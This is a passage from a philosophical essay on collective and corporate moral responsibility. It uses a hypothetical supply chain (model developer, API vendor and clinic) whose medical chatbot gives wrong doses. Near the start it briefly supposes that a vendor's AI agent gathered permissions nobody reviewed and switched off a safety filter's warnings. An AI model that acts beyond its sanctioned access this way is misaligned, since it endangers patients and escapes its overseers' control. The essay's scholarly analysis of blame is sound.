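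Pettit feared that people could use artificial agents to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up an agent for that purpose is indirectly to blame for what it does. Their reply covers deliberate schemes, but an agent can also accumulate permissions without anyone planning it. One manager at the vendor might have let the agent adjust billing alerts, and another might have extended this to all alerts, without either realising that these included the filter's warnings. Both managers might have reasonable excuses, but the vendor could still be at fault because it was able to review the agent's permissions as a whole and did not.

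That failure also satisfies Storrs-Fox's condition, because people at the vendor could have carried out the review and understood why it mattered. The vendor may therefore escape blame for switching off the filter, but not for leaving the agent in control of it. The vendor also has no new excuse for withholding the developer's finding, unless an AI agent handled the developer's reports as well.

### AI agents that deal for firms

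AI agents can also conduct business between firms. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent accepts the vendor's terms, including a promise that a nurse will read every warning, and nobody at the clinic sees the terms. If the purchasing agent fills an agential role, its acceptance could count as the clinic's own, and on Gilbert's theory the two firms would be jointly committed. The clinic would then break its promise if it stopped having a nurse read the warnings. Its staff could say they did not know about the promise, but the clinic had authorised the agent to make promises for it and could have checked them.

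The three firms' AI agents might even do the work of a joint board. If they continually exchanged test results and staffing records and adjusted the chatbot together, they could discover that the model gave wrong doses and that nobody was reading the warnings. A supply chain organised this way might meet List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent even if nobody meant to create one. But according to Storrs-Fox's argument, the group would not be to blame for its decisions unless people at the firms had a suitable part in them.

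Storrs-Fox recommends that, as far as possible, AI agents act only as members of mixed groups, so that a group can answer for what they do. For agents that work between firms, somebody would have to decide beforehand which firm each agent acts for and who at that firm can overrule it.

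## Objections to blaming groups

Many philosophers deny that a firm can deserve blame, however well organised it is. If they are right, any blame for the patient's harm in the dosage case must fall on people inside the three firms, and for some of the harm there may be nobody to blame. To see who might be to blame, suppose that the developer's release committee knew about the wrong doses and voted two to one to release the model, with the researcher against. Suppose also that at the vendor, a purchasing team filed the developer's report, and a product team that never saw it left the filter off. The two teams worked separately because a series of past managers had each made changes for sensible reasons. Finally, suppose that the three partners who run the clinic all voted to drop the nurse and launch the chatbot.

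### Only individuals act

After the Nuremberg trials, philosophers debated whether the German people as a whole were responsible for Nazi crimes. H. D. Lewis rejected the whole idea in 1948, writing that "it is the individual who is the sole bearer of moral responsibility". He thought that nobody can be responsible for what another person does, and that taking collective responsibility seriously would destroy the responsibility of individuals. Mäkelä (2013), in *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism*, describes how later critics turned this into an argument about action:

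1. Only something that acts can deserve blame.
2. Behaviour is action only if it begins with an intention.
3. A group has no mind of its own, so it cannot form intentions.
4. So only individuals act, and "the company did it" is shorthand for what some of them did.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that people are responsible for an act when they carry out their own intention with their own body. A company has no body, and its employees each move their own. On this account, setting a vendor's default is the act of whoever typed it in, not of the vendor. Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, still calls corporate moral agency a fallacy and wants business ethics to rely more on political philosophy and the rule of law when it deals with companies.

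Some defenders of group responsibility reply by pointing to how people talk about groups. David Cooper observed that a club survives changes of membership, so statements about the club do not imply statements about particular people. Peter French noted that some descriptions fit only groups, since one person cannot disband or pass an amendment. These examples show that talk about groups isn't always shorthand for talk about their members, but they don't establish much about blame. A crowd can have an average age, which no single person can, but that doesn't mean the crowd can be at fault.

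David Copp argues more directly that it is sometimes correct to blame a group and a mistake to blame any of its members. Blame requires an agent, so in these cases the group must be an agent over and above its members. Lewis would deny that such cases exist, so the argument will persuade few people who already agree with Lewis.

A better reply is that some groups do form intentions. As List and Pettit showed, a committee can reach a decision that most of its members oppose, and its staff then carry it out as the committee's decision. Velasquez is right that some person must act whenever a company does, but that person's own aims may explain very little. If the vendor's policy is to ship filters switched off, a new employee will ship them that way too. An individualist can blame whoever wrote the policy. But that person may have written it years ago for customers who had no patients, and in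 that case nobody intended to leave a medical chatbot without warnings. Velasquez could consistently accept this and call the missing warnings an accident, but that treats the policy as outside the vendor's control, although the vendor could have reviewed it at any time.

The objection therefore fails against a firm with a working decision procedure, but it is much stronger against groups without one, including the supply chain as a whole.

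If it did succeed against firms, the two committee members who voted for release and the three partners would bear most of the blame for what the developer and the clinic did. The vendor's staff would bear little, because the product team made a routine choice without the relevant report and the purchasing team filed the report as it filed all the others. Each team might deserve mild blame for not asking questions, but most of the blame the vendor seems to deserve would fall on nobody. Lewis's own standard would leave even more blame unassigned, because he thought people were guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. If the committee members and the partners thought their decisions were acceptable, they would be blameless too.

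### Companies cannot feel guilty

People who blame someone usually want that person to see what they did and feel bad about it. This suggests another argument against blaming companies:

1. An agent can deserve blame only if it can feel guilt.
2. Only a conscious being can feel guilt.
3. A company is not conscious.
4. So a company cannot deserve blame.

The link between blame and guilt has some support. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, whose account of responsibility Mäkelä uses, lists psychopathy alongside extreme youth among the conditions that exempt people from responsibility. If someone can recite moral rules but never feels guilty, it may seem more fitting to contain the danger they pose than to reproach them, and the same might be true of a company.

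In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that companies can meet this requirement. According to LeBar (2019), they hold that a full moral agent must be able to act freely, in some relevant sense, and to recognise moral considerations and act on them. They also require it to be capable of reactive attitudes, the responses people have to good and bad treatment, particularly guilt and indignation. The company itself must have this capacity, so its employees' shame is not enough. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, a state that plays the same role as guilt in a person.

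A guilty person tends to admit the wrong, try to repair it and take more care in future. Suppose that after the accident the vendor investigates, tells the patient what went wrong, checks every other customer whose filter is off, and sends out the developer's finding even though this costs it sales. If its procedures reliably produce this response when it discovers it has done wrong, it has something that works like guilt. How the vendor behaves when making amends is expensive and no outsider is watching would be better evidence of such a state than a statement of regret its lawyers wrote to limit damages, which would be weak evidence.

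LeBar insists that defenders of corporate moral agency must find the relevant capacities in the collective itself, not just in its members. If the vendor investigates only because two conscientious engineers keep pressing for it, the engineers are the ones who feel guilt, and the response will probably stop when they leave. But if the vendor's rules require an investigation, and even managers who feel no guilt would carry it out properly, there is more reason to credit the response to the vendor.

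A defender of companies can also dispute that consciousness matters so much. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that consciousness isn't sufficient for responsibility, since children and people with dementia are conscious but others don't normally hold them responsible. Courtenage argues that it isn't necessary either, because people boycott companies that pollute rivers while knowing that companies feel nothing. This is weaker evidence, because the practice could be mistaken, and Courtenage admits that it rests on consensus. Courtenage also reports a compromise by Stephanie Collins, who thinks responsibility requires a felt awareness that one will do wrong, but allows a group's human members to have that awareness on the group's behalf.

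How far the reply succeeds depends on what blame is for. A patient who wants a firm to admit fault and adopt a safer default setting can get both even if the firm feels nothing. But if blame means that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, a functional equivalent of feeling is not enough, and the objection still holds. Most complaints against companies make sense as the first kind of blame.

If companies did need real feelings to be blameworthy, one could still call the vendor's withholding of the developer's finding wrong, but only in the way one might call a policy bad. Blame would go to the people at each firm who were at fault, again mainly the committee's majority and the clinic's partners, and hardly anyone would be to blame for the vendor's silence. An engineer at the vendor might feel terrible about the accident, but that would not be evidence that the engineer had done anything wrong.

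### Groups are designed

Founders give a company its purpose and its rules. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that this makes it unfair to blame the company, even if it is an agent:

1. Responsibility requires autonomy, which includes control over one's values and the ability to reflect on them.
2. A group's basic values come from the purpose for which its members created it.
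3. Its ability to reflect depends on a decision procedure that its members also designed.
4. It acts only through its members, who keep control of their own parts.
5. So the group is a subordinate agent, and responsibility ultimately lies with the members.

Hakli and Mäkelä challenge Pettit more seriously than Lewis does, because they accept that a committee's view can differ from its members' views. They argue that the members wanted a procedure with that effect, so the difference is part of the members' design and does not make the committee independent of them.

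Their concern about origins belongs to a wider debate about whether an agent's past affects its responsibility. Alfred Mele imagines Beth, a philosopher with many interests, whose dean wants her to work as hard as her colleague Ann. Without Beth's knowledge, the dean hires brainwashers who replace her values with Ann's. Beth now thinks and works exactly as Ann does, but she does not seem to do so freely. Historicists conclude that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to be as it is, while structuralists think only the agent's present make-up matters.

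Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, argue that historicism, as it stands, excuses too many companies. In each of their four examples, someone else gave the company the feature that led to the harm. Mele's principle excuses agents whose long-held values someone has recently and radically changed without their consent.

| Company | What others imposed on it | What happened next | Does Mele's principle excuse it? |
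|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | An administrator made a committee vote only on premises | It cut safety engineers' hours, delayed maintenance and raised output, and workers died | yes |
| Mining company | Its founders gave three departments wide freedom but slow communications | Each department cut costs, and a dam collapsed | no |
| Phone maker | Its founders set it up to profit from phones | It used minerals whose sale funded violence | no |
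| Clothing company | Its owners sold shares to the public, creating a duty to maximise profit | It came to rely on sweatshop labour | yes |

A stricter principle from Michael McKenna excuses all four companies, because none of them had a chance to examine the feature before acting on it. But Collins and de Haan think all four are responsible. This conflict leaves three options: give up group responsibility, give up historicism, or revise historicism. They revise it by adding two conditions under which manipulation excuses an agent.

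On one view, an agent is excused if manipulation directly caused the act even though the agent did everything that could reasonably be expected to avoid being manipulated. Beth, who was brainwashed, had no reason to expect it. Companies, however, know that owners, managers and investors will try to change them, and they can take precautions. The factory could have written worker safety into its constitution so that no committee vote could override it.

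Under the second, an agent has an excuse if the manipulation bypassed its deliberation and determined how it would act. The phone maker's founders gave it a goal, but the company still decided how to make its phones. Collins and de Haan hold that the more discretion an agent keeps, the more responsible it is.

Collins and de Haan's proposal has two weaknesses. First, a new company cannot take precautions before it exists, so the mining company and the phone maker seem to have done all that anyone could expect of them. Collins and de Haan could answer that nobody can manipulate an agent that does not exist yet, but they describe the founders' choices as manipulation. Second, they start from the judgment that these companies are responsible, which Hakli and Mäkelä reject. They do show a problem with rejecting it, because people do not choose their upbringing either, and a rule that excused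 every company with a bad start might excuse many people too.

Courtenage also defends holding groups responsible, comparing design to a form of manipulation in which people act on their own beliefs and desires but someone else has planted them. Courtenage argues that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. Design therefore excuses machines, because even a machine that rewrites its own code does so by standards that came from its original design. Courtenage allows, though, that a sufficiently loose design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. Design does not excuse companies, because they consist of people whose wills it does not control, so the manipulation is never total. For example, a board can rewrite the company's articles because its members have come to care about pollution.

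Hakli and Mäkelä agree that members remain in control of a group, but conclude from this that the members are responsible instead of the group. They think this argument does not fully carry over to robots, which can run without continuous human control. To argue that robots are not responsible either, they rely on Mele's point about history. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they also argue that hybrids of people and machines are not responsible.

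Courtenage's reply addresses the worry about manipulation, but not the worry that a group's freedom comes only from its members. The answer to the second worry depends on how much the members control. The clinic's three partners set its goals, make its decisions and can easily change its rules, so blaming the clinic adds little to blaming the three of them together. At the vendor, each employee controls one part of the work, and perhaps nobody understands how the parts combine. It is hard to see why controlling a part should make anyone responsible for a combination they could not foresee.

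If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, almost all of the clinic's share of blame falls on its partners. In earlier work with Seumas Miller, Mäkelä argued that members who act together are each individually responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others. This description fits the partners well and the developer's committee fairly well. The vendor's two teams were not acting together in any useful sense, so its share would have to be traced to the past managers who designed the arrangement. Since each of them acted sensibly, a large part of that share would remain unassigned.

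The vendor cannot shift the blame to its founders by arguing that they designed it to act as it did. They may have set it up to make money by selling access to models, but that goal did not require it to withhold a safety report. Sending the report to customers would have cost very little.

### Punishment falls on innocent people

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry whose sinking Pettit used in arguing for corporate responsibility, left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed requests for one. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh was willing to assume that a company can be responsible in such a case, but argued that holding it criminally responsible would still be wrong:

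1. A company can bear a penalty only through people, such as its shareholders, employees and customers.
2. If those people deserve the penalty, the law can hold them responsible individually, and the company's responsibility is redundant.
3. If they do not deserve it, the penalty is unfair.
4. So holding a company responsible is either redundant or unfair.

A fine on the ferry company might have lowered its dividends, denied its staff a pay rise or raised the price of a crossing. The legal scholar Eric Colvin had defended such fines by arguing that shareholders take the profits and can demand safety systems or sell their shares. Den Hartogh replied that sharing in profits is a good reason to make shareholders pay compensation, but compensation does not express blame. He added that if shareholders could have prevented the harm, the law could blame them for failing to do so. He thought the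 same points applied to blame outside the courts.

Pettit answered in 2009 by separating three things that people in a company can be responsible for. Enactors are responsible for what they personally did, or failed to do, in carrying out the company's act. People who set up the company or keep it going are responsible for doing so. Members also share equal responsibility for the company's act simply because they are members. Membership requires some influence over what the company does, however small, so it excludes mere hired hands. A deckhand on the ferry might count as a member if he could have raised safety at a union meeting.

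On this view there is no double counting, because each kind of responsibility is for a different act. The company's responsibility is not redundant either, because both the enactors and the people who keep the company going may have excuses. For example, someone may stay in a badly run firm because leaving would be too great a sacrifice. Pettit asked in return whether it would be fair to let organised groups harm people and escape blame whenever each member had an excuse.

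Pettit's reply works well against the charge that blaming groups is redundant, but less well against the charge that it is unfair. A deckhand who had repeatedly warned his managers would still bear as much member responsibility as the managers who ignored him, and having a little influence seems a poor reason for that. Customers who pay higher fares are not members, so Pettit's account does not justify making them bear any of the cost.

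But the objection concerns penalties more than blame. Prison sentences also hurt innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and nobody concludes that the prisoner was not to blame. A patient who resents the vendor need not resent its receptionist. Penalties for companies should therefore do as little damage as possible to people who had no part in the wrong. A public apology and an order to change the default setting would do less damage than a large fine. Pettit thought that widespread condemnation might sometimes be punishment enough.

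Den Hartogh would replace corporate punishment with a chain of individual duties. The law would require the people best placed to fix dangerous procedures to do so, and hold them responsible if they did not. If they lacked the power, responsibility would pass upwards, in the last resort to the owners. In the dosage case, it would pass from the vendor's two teams to the senior managers who could have connected them, and then perhaps to the shareholders. If such duties had existed beforehand, little of the vendor's responsibility might be left unassigned. Without them, the managers are to blame only if they should have noticed the problem anyway, and nobody may be responsible, again, for some of the vendor's share.

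The clinic example illustrates den Hartogh's worry about fairness. Its partners might cover a fine by offering fewer appointments, and the harmed patient would then bear part of the penalty. The partners could not pass on blame addressed to them personally.

### Blaming the company is unnecessary

The last objection is that there is no need to blame companies, even if they are agents and penalizing them is fair. On this view, members control what their company does and can therefore bear the blame for it, while blaming the company as well helps them avoid that blame.

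Lars Moen's *Against Corporate Responsibility* supports the claim about control by arguing that members can vote strategically. Den Hartogh reaches a similar conclusion without relying on strategy. He imagines a judge who privately believes that a defendant is guilty but must disregard the evidence because the police obtained it illegally. The judge's ruling differs from his private opinion, but it is still his ruling. Likewise, when three judges follow their court's procedure to a verdict that each privately rejects, the verdict is still theirs. If they do not want it to be theirs, they can resign or alert someone outside. On this view, even the developer's researcher, who voted against release, shares responsibility for it unless he or she took such a step. This standard is demanding, but not absurd when the committee knew that the model gave wrong doses of medicine.

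The argument works well for committees but badly for work divided among employees. Nobody at the vendor voted on whether to combine an unsafe model with a filter that was off, so employees had no chance to vote strategically or disown a joint ruling. An employee can control a decision only if they have some idea that the company is making it.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* raises a practical version of the objection. It assumes that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that people should not attribute it to them, because doing so conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society and achieves nothing desirable that couldn't be achieved by other means. Even if this is right, it does not show that the vendor is blameless, since a person can deserve blame that would be pointless to express. It is also doubtful that other means would achieve as much. An injured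 patient rarely knows who inside a company did what, and a complaint against the company gives its managers a reason to find out. If patients could blame only individuals, they would have to investigate before complaining.

Pettit worried that people would set up companies so that each of them had an excuse. Den Hartogh replied that anyone who arranges this is to blame, and so is anyone who carelessly lets it happen. This reply does not cover the vendor's past managers, who neither planned the separation of the two teams nor had any obvious reason to see it as dangerous.

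Pettit's distinction between different acts gives a reason to think that blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, so blaming a company need not give its employees a place to hide. The ferry company can be to blame for running ships without a warning light, and the crew member for sleeping through his duty, without either reducing the other's fault. If only individuals are blamed, the search may stop at the person nearest the harm. On the ferry, it might have stopped at the sleeping crew member and never reached the managers who had refused the light.

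The objection therefore succeeds where the members made the decision together and understood it, and fails where nobody did. If we accepted it fully, the product manager and the lawyer at the developer would bear most of the blame for the release, since either could have stopped it by voting differently. The clinic's vote was unanimous, so no single partner could have changed the outcome, but all three wanted it and none has much of an excuse. The vendor's current managers would be to blame for whatever they should have noticed about the two teams. If that was very little, the patient would have almost nobody to blame for the missing warning about doses, even though the vendor had the report in its files.

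## Responsibility of groups that are not agents

The dosage chain is not a group agent, because the firms have no common way of forming judgments. Some philosophers think it could still be to blame, because several parties can be responsible together for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone, even if they never formed an organisation. On this view, the three firms might be at fault for not setting up a channel to carry test findings down the chain and incident reports back up.

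### Feinberg's four models

In 1968 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described four ways a group can be responsible for harm. The navy crew and drunk driver examples below come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Model | Who is at fault | Example | Counterpart in AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | One or a few members | A navy keeps a whole crew on board because several sailors misbehaved | All three firms pay for the vendor's silence |
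| Common fault | Every member, though only some cause harm | Many people drive home drunk and one hits somebody | Many clinics run unchecked chatbots and one patient is harmed |
| Contributory fault of every member | Every member, each for a contribution | Rioters loot a shop together | Each firm's lapse helps to leave the patient without a warning |
| Collective fault | The group, but not its members one by one | Train passengers give in to a lone robber | The firms have no reporting channel, and none could have built one alone |

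Liability without fault can determine who pays, but not who deserves blame. Feinberg held that people can be responsible for what others did but not guilty of it, and Hannah Arendt agreed in *Collective Responsibility* (1987).

Collective fault is the most disputed model. In Feinberg's example of a train robbery, the passengers could have overpowered the robber by rushing at him together, though he might have shot one or two of them. Nobody has a duty to be a hero, so no passenger was at fault for staying seated. Feinberg still thought that the group had a fault, since nobody in a whole carful of people resisted.

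### Held's passengers

Virginia Held discussed a similar case in 1970, but one that did not require heroism. Strangers in a subway car watch one man beat another to death. Two or more of them could very probably have stopped him without serious injury, but nobody intervenes. Held considers this "random collection" of people morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

Held set conditions on this. The action needed must be "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome clearly favourable, according to the passage quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021). The parties must also be aware of what they are doing. Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016) recounts her example of a man who throws a bomb into a house. He is responsible for killing the person inside even if he thought the house was empty, but someone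 who rings a doorbell without knowing that it will set off a bomb is not responsible for the result. Held thought that a random collection could be aware of an attack through its members, even if nobody could say exactly which of them had noticed.

In another of Held's examples, three pedestrians find a man with a bleeding leg trapped in a collapsed building. They can see that they must act but cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held concludes that they are responsible for failing to organise themselves to make a decision. This example of a duty to organise fits firms better than the subway case does, because firms seldom see a harm as it happens.

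Held thought that if the collection is responsible, so is every member, though perhaps "in significantly different proportions". Schmid objects with the case of a passenger who calls the police and then asks the others to help stop the attack. The other passengers avoid eye contact, and the victim suffers more harm before the police arrive. The passenger who called belongs to the group that failed to act, but seems to deserve no blame at all.

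Other critics doubt that Held's examples require holding the group itself responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only individual failings among the three pedestrians, none of whom was willing to take charge. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports Stanley Bates's point that Held's groups already have an informal way of deciding, since their members discuss what to do. Petersson also notes that Held left aside whether the responsible parties deserve blame. Held's examples make a good case that strangers can have a duty to cooperate, but a weaker case that the group itself deserves blame.

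### Whether a duty needs an agent

People are usually at fault for doing nothing only if they had a duty to act. That gives critics a more general argument:

1. Only an agent can have a duty.
2. An agent has a duty to do something only if it can do it.
3. No single passenger can safely stop the attacker, and the passengers together are not an agent.
4. So nobody has a duty to stop him.

In *Joint Moral Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) replies that if several agents can do something together, they can have a joint duty to do it. The passengers themselves hold this duty, so no further agent is needed to hold it. She describes a real accident from 2011 in which a motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car. The first passers-by who tried to lift the car were too few, but eight people eventually managed it. One person pushing alone would have achieved nothing, so each had a duty to help lift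 only because they had a joint duty to free him.

Schwenkenbecher thinks joint duties are rare among strangers. They arise only if the group and its goal are definite, each person's task is clear, cooperation is fairly easy, and nobody has to make a disproportionate sacrifice. People who do not know of each other's existence cannot have a joint duty.

Stephanie Collins keeps the first premise, since she holds that only groups with a decision-making procedure can have duties. According to Björnsson's *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures*, Collins takes talk of other groups' duties to mean that each member has a "coordination duty", a duty to take steps towards the result in response to the others, or to express willingness to do so. This makes little practical difference for the subway passengers, because each of them should still look round, speak up and be ready to join in.

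The two views lead to different conclusions when coordination is hopeless. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, imagines fifteen children drifting out to sea on air mattresses. Three of them have a parent on the beach. Each parent could swim out and save one child, or any two parents could launch a lifeboat and save all fifteen. But all three parents are racists who do not care about the other twelve children, so each saves only their own.

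No parent could have saved all the children, because the other two would have refused to help. Suppose each parent could also see that trying to persuade the others would put their own child at risk. Then none of them had a duty even to attempt a joint rescue, and Collins's coordination duties seem not to apply. Yet twelve children are lost because of the parents' racism. Björnsson concludes that the three parents are together to blame for an outcome that none of them is individually to blame for.

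He explains this with two definitions:

- A group has an obligation to do something if and only if doing it is morally important, and the group would be sure to do it, in a normal way, if its members cared as morality can demand of them.
- A group is to blame for something if and only if it is bad, and the explanation for it, in a normal way, is that the members did not care as morality can demand of them.

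The phrase "in a normal way" excludes flukes, such as a failed attempt to free a lifeboat that happens to attract the coast guard. Neither definition requires the group to have beliefs or intentions. Both also apply to a single person, treated as a group of one, which is why Björnsson thinks collective blame is real blame.

Petersson blames a group for an omission only if the omission is explained by attitudes in which the members think of themselves as acting as a unit. Without such a limit, he argues, blame would spread too far. If two people could have lifted a girder off an injured man and nobody did, then every pair of people who failed to lift it was causally involved in his death. The three parents probably fail Petersson's test, since each was thinking only of one child. That result is hard to accept, which favours Björnsson's account. The critics' argument shows that no extra agent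 on the beach had the duty, but not that the parents had no duty together.

### The vendor and the clinic on the beach

The vendor and the clinic were in a similar position to the parents, since neither could have supplied a warning alone. If the vendor left the filter off and the clinic dropped the nurse because neither cared enough about patients, then on Björnsson's account they are jointly to blame for the missing warning.

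The result changes if one of them has a good excuse. In another version of the beach case, two parents refuse to launch the boat because they have convincing but misleading evidence that it leaks. The third is as racist as before. Björnsson holds that the three are not to blame for failing to save the other children, and that the third is to blame only for her attitude and for not asking the others to help. Similarly, if the clinic had good reason to spend its money on another doctor and to think the chatbot safe without a nurse, the vendor would be to blame for a careless default setting but not for the missing warning.

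This result is odd, because the vendor could defend itself by proving that the clinic had behaved well. On the NESS test, the vendor's lapse was a cause of the harm whatever the clinic's motives were. Björnsson could answer that the vendor, unlike the racist parent, could have acted without anyone's help by sending the clinic the developer's report, and so can be individually to blame for its silence.

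### Young's forward-looking responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was less interested in blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who cannot find an affordable flat near her work and faces homelessness. No landlord or employer has treated her especially badly. Many people follow the accepted rules of the housing and labour markets, and their combined actions put people like her at risk. Young calls this structural injustice.

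Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by joining with others. Contributing does not make people guilty, though her theory still allows blame for those who did something identifiably wrong. How much each person should do depends on their power to change the structure, how far they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

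An AI industry in which firms don't share knowledge of faults with the parties they contract with could be a structure of this kind, even if every firm follows normal practice. The vendor has the most power to change it, and clinics have a strong interest in changing it. A single clinic has little influence, but an association of clinics might get a vendor to share its test findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether people have a forward-looking responsibility to create a body capable of putting a harm right if none exists. Young would answer that they have to organise somehow, though not necessarily as a single agent.

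Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to the book, that people cannot be responsible for acting in future without eventually being to blame if they don't. This seems right, and it matters for the three firms. A vendor new to the market may have had no time to build a reporting system. But if it still has none after several years of selling access to medical services, it has failed to meet its responsibility.

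### Whether the firms had to set up a channel

The firms were better placed to cooperate than the train passengers, who were strangers with only moments to act and no agreement to rely on. The firms had more time, and their lawyers could have added a reporting clause to their contracts. They were also selling the service that created the danger, whereas the passengers had no part in the attack. Schwenkenbecher has to assume, for the sake of argument, that duties to help are as strict as duties not to harm, but the case against the firms does not depend on that assumption.

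But the passengers could all see the attack, while each firm knew only some of the facts. The developer and the clinic didn't know of each other, so on Schwenkenbecher's conditions they had no joint duty. The vendor could have had one with each of them. If both pairs had agreed to pass on what they learned, the developer and the clinic would have had a working channel through the vendor, even though the three firms never met.

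A permanent channel is also a bigger undertaking than lifting a car. Schwenkenbecher thinks joint duties are probably weaker outside emergencies, and that a lasting problem such as poor public safety mainly requires institutions. Held's duty to organise is therefore the better model, provided the firms meet her conditions.

No firm could have known that this patient was in danger. But it should have been obvious that anyone using the model for medical advice would need to know that it gave wrong doses. Passing on an existing report takes very little effort, so the expected outcome of doing so was also clearly favourable. The duty to pass on test findings is therefore hard to deny.

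The duty to report incidents is less certain because a reporting system has more drawbacks. Clinics have to protect patients' privacy, and a firm's lawyers may worry that written reports will help someone sue it. These concerns are reasons to design the system carefully, for instance by leaving out patients' names, but they do not justify having no system. A clinic that had already seen one wrong dose would have had a much stronger duty to report than one that had seen no problems.

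### Who had to start

When several firms share a duty, each can wait for the others to act. Schwenkenbecher holds that members must do their part if they have good reason to think there is a joint duty, unless they have good reason to think that too few others will help or that enough already are. A firm that never asked the others can hardly claim to know that they would have refused. Aas (2015) is stricter, arguing in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that even a reasonable belief that the others will do nothing is not a sufficient excuse.

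The vendor had the strongest duty to act first, because it was the only firm that dealt with both of the others, it had the developer's report, and it could have written to all its customers at once. The developer could have required the vendor to pass on its findings as a condition of selling access to the model, then checked that it complied. The developer did document the fault, much like a passenger who calls out once and gets no answer. Whether that was enough depends on how dangerous the developer knew the fault to be.

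The clinic had the least influence, but it could have asked the vendor what tests had shown about medical advice and told the vendor that nobody would be reading the warnings. If the vendor had not answered, the clinic would have had a reason to delay the chatbot.

If the developer and the clinic had both pressed for a channel and the vendor had refused, those two firms would have been in the position of Schmid's willing passenger. Schmid holds that the failure would still belong to the whole group, but that responsibility for it would pass to the party that refused. He applies this only to groups whose members are aware of the situation together, and the three firms did not have that shared awareness.

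The group with a duty to share information may also extend beyond the three firms. Björnsson's rough rule is to include those who would have been involved if everyone had cared as they should. If another clinic had already seen the same model give a wrong dose and told nobody, it would belong to the group even though it had no connection with the patient.

### What each firm's part was

None of these accounts gives a method for working out each firm's share of blame, though Held allows that the shares can differ. Schwenkenbecher holds that if nobody acts, each party can be to blame for the group's whole failure, because each refusal was enough to prevent some possible joint action. On this view, the clinic that never asked a question would bear much the same blame as the vendor that withheld the answer.

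Even the duties are hard to divide. Schulz, in *So What's My Part?*, examines how difficult it is to work out what each person ought to do from what people ought to do together. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, argue that several agents can have an obligation together without each being obligated to contribute. If they are right, the firms could together have had a duty to create a channel even though one of them, perhaps the clinic, had no duty to help.

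Young's criteria rank the firms by what each should do next, and they probably put the vendor first. A new owner of the vendor might therefore have to do most of the work on a channel while deserving no blame for the accident. Björnsson's account is more helpful for judging blame, because firms can fall short of the care they owed by different amounts. A vendor that decided to hide the report cared less about patients than one that forgot to send it, even though the clinic would have been equally uninformed either way.

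## Each firm's blame for its part in the harm

Other accounts focus on what each firm did to bring about the wrong dose, rather than on groups. Much of a supplier's wrongdoing is helping someone else do wrong or making it easier, which philosophers call complicity. Philosophers disagree about whether complicity requires taking part in a shared project or only contributing to what the other party does.

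### Participation or trade

So many aircraft took part in the 1945 firebombing of Dresden that no single crew changed how many civilians died. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the philosopher who used this example most, calls any crew member who concluded from this that the deaths had nothing to do with him morally defective.

Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people are accountable for a wrong that others do, or a harm that others cause, when they intentionally participate in it, even if their own part made no difference. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out and criticises this principle. It conflicts with two common beliefs: that people are accountable only for harms they made a difference to, and that they are accountable only for events they controlled. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) uses the principle to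 explain how individuals can share the blame for a genocide that none of them committed alone.

In Kutz's sense, a person participates when they act intending to do their part in something a group does. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, the picnic is the reason for both purchases, and each can say "we had a picnic".

A shopkeeper who sells wine for a picnic contributes to it, and may guess what the wine is for, but we wouldn't normally say that he takes part in the picnic. An API vendor that sells to a clinic on standard terms seems to be in much the same position. It would have made the same sale to a bank, and its actions can be explained without mentioning the clinic's chatbot.

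Kutz argues that denying participation in a project does not by itself excuse someone. His example is Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, who researches a technology the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it only trains models, since it trains them for other firms to build services on. But the larger project here, the sale of AI services, is very general. If taking part in it were enough to make a firm accountable, the developer would be accountable for every harm that any customer caused, and so would the company that designed its chips.

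Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz's account depends too much on psychology. People who are good at deceiving themselves could go on sincerely believing that they only work in the lab. She would ask instead whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation. This version suits firms better, because outsiders can see a contract more easily than a state of mind. Suppose a vendor sells a clinic a "clinical assistant", sends engineers to adapt it to the clinic's patients and takes a fee for each consultation. It cannot coherently describe itself as a seller of general-purpose computing, though a vendor whose customers sign up online with a credit card usually can.

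Participation may still be the wrong basis for blame. In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) argues that the leading participation-based theories give no compelling reason to hold participants responsible for what other members do. Suppose the vendor's engineers had worked closely with the clinic, and the clinic then dropped the nurse without telling them. The joint project alone would be a poor reason to blame the vendor for that decision. It would be fairer to blame the vendor for never asking who would read the warnings.

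### Degrees of complicity

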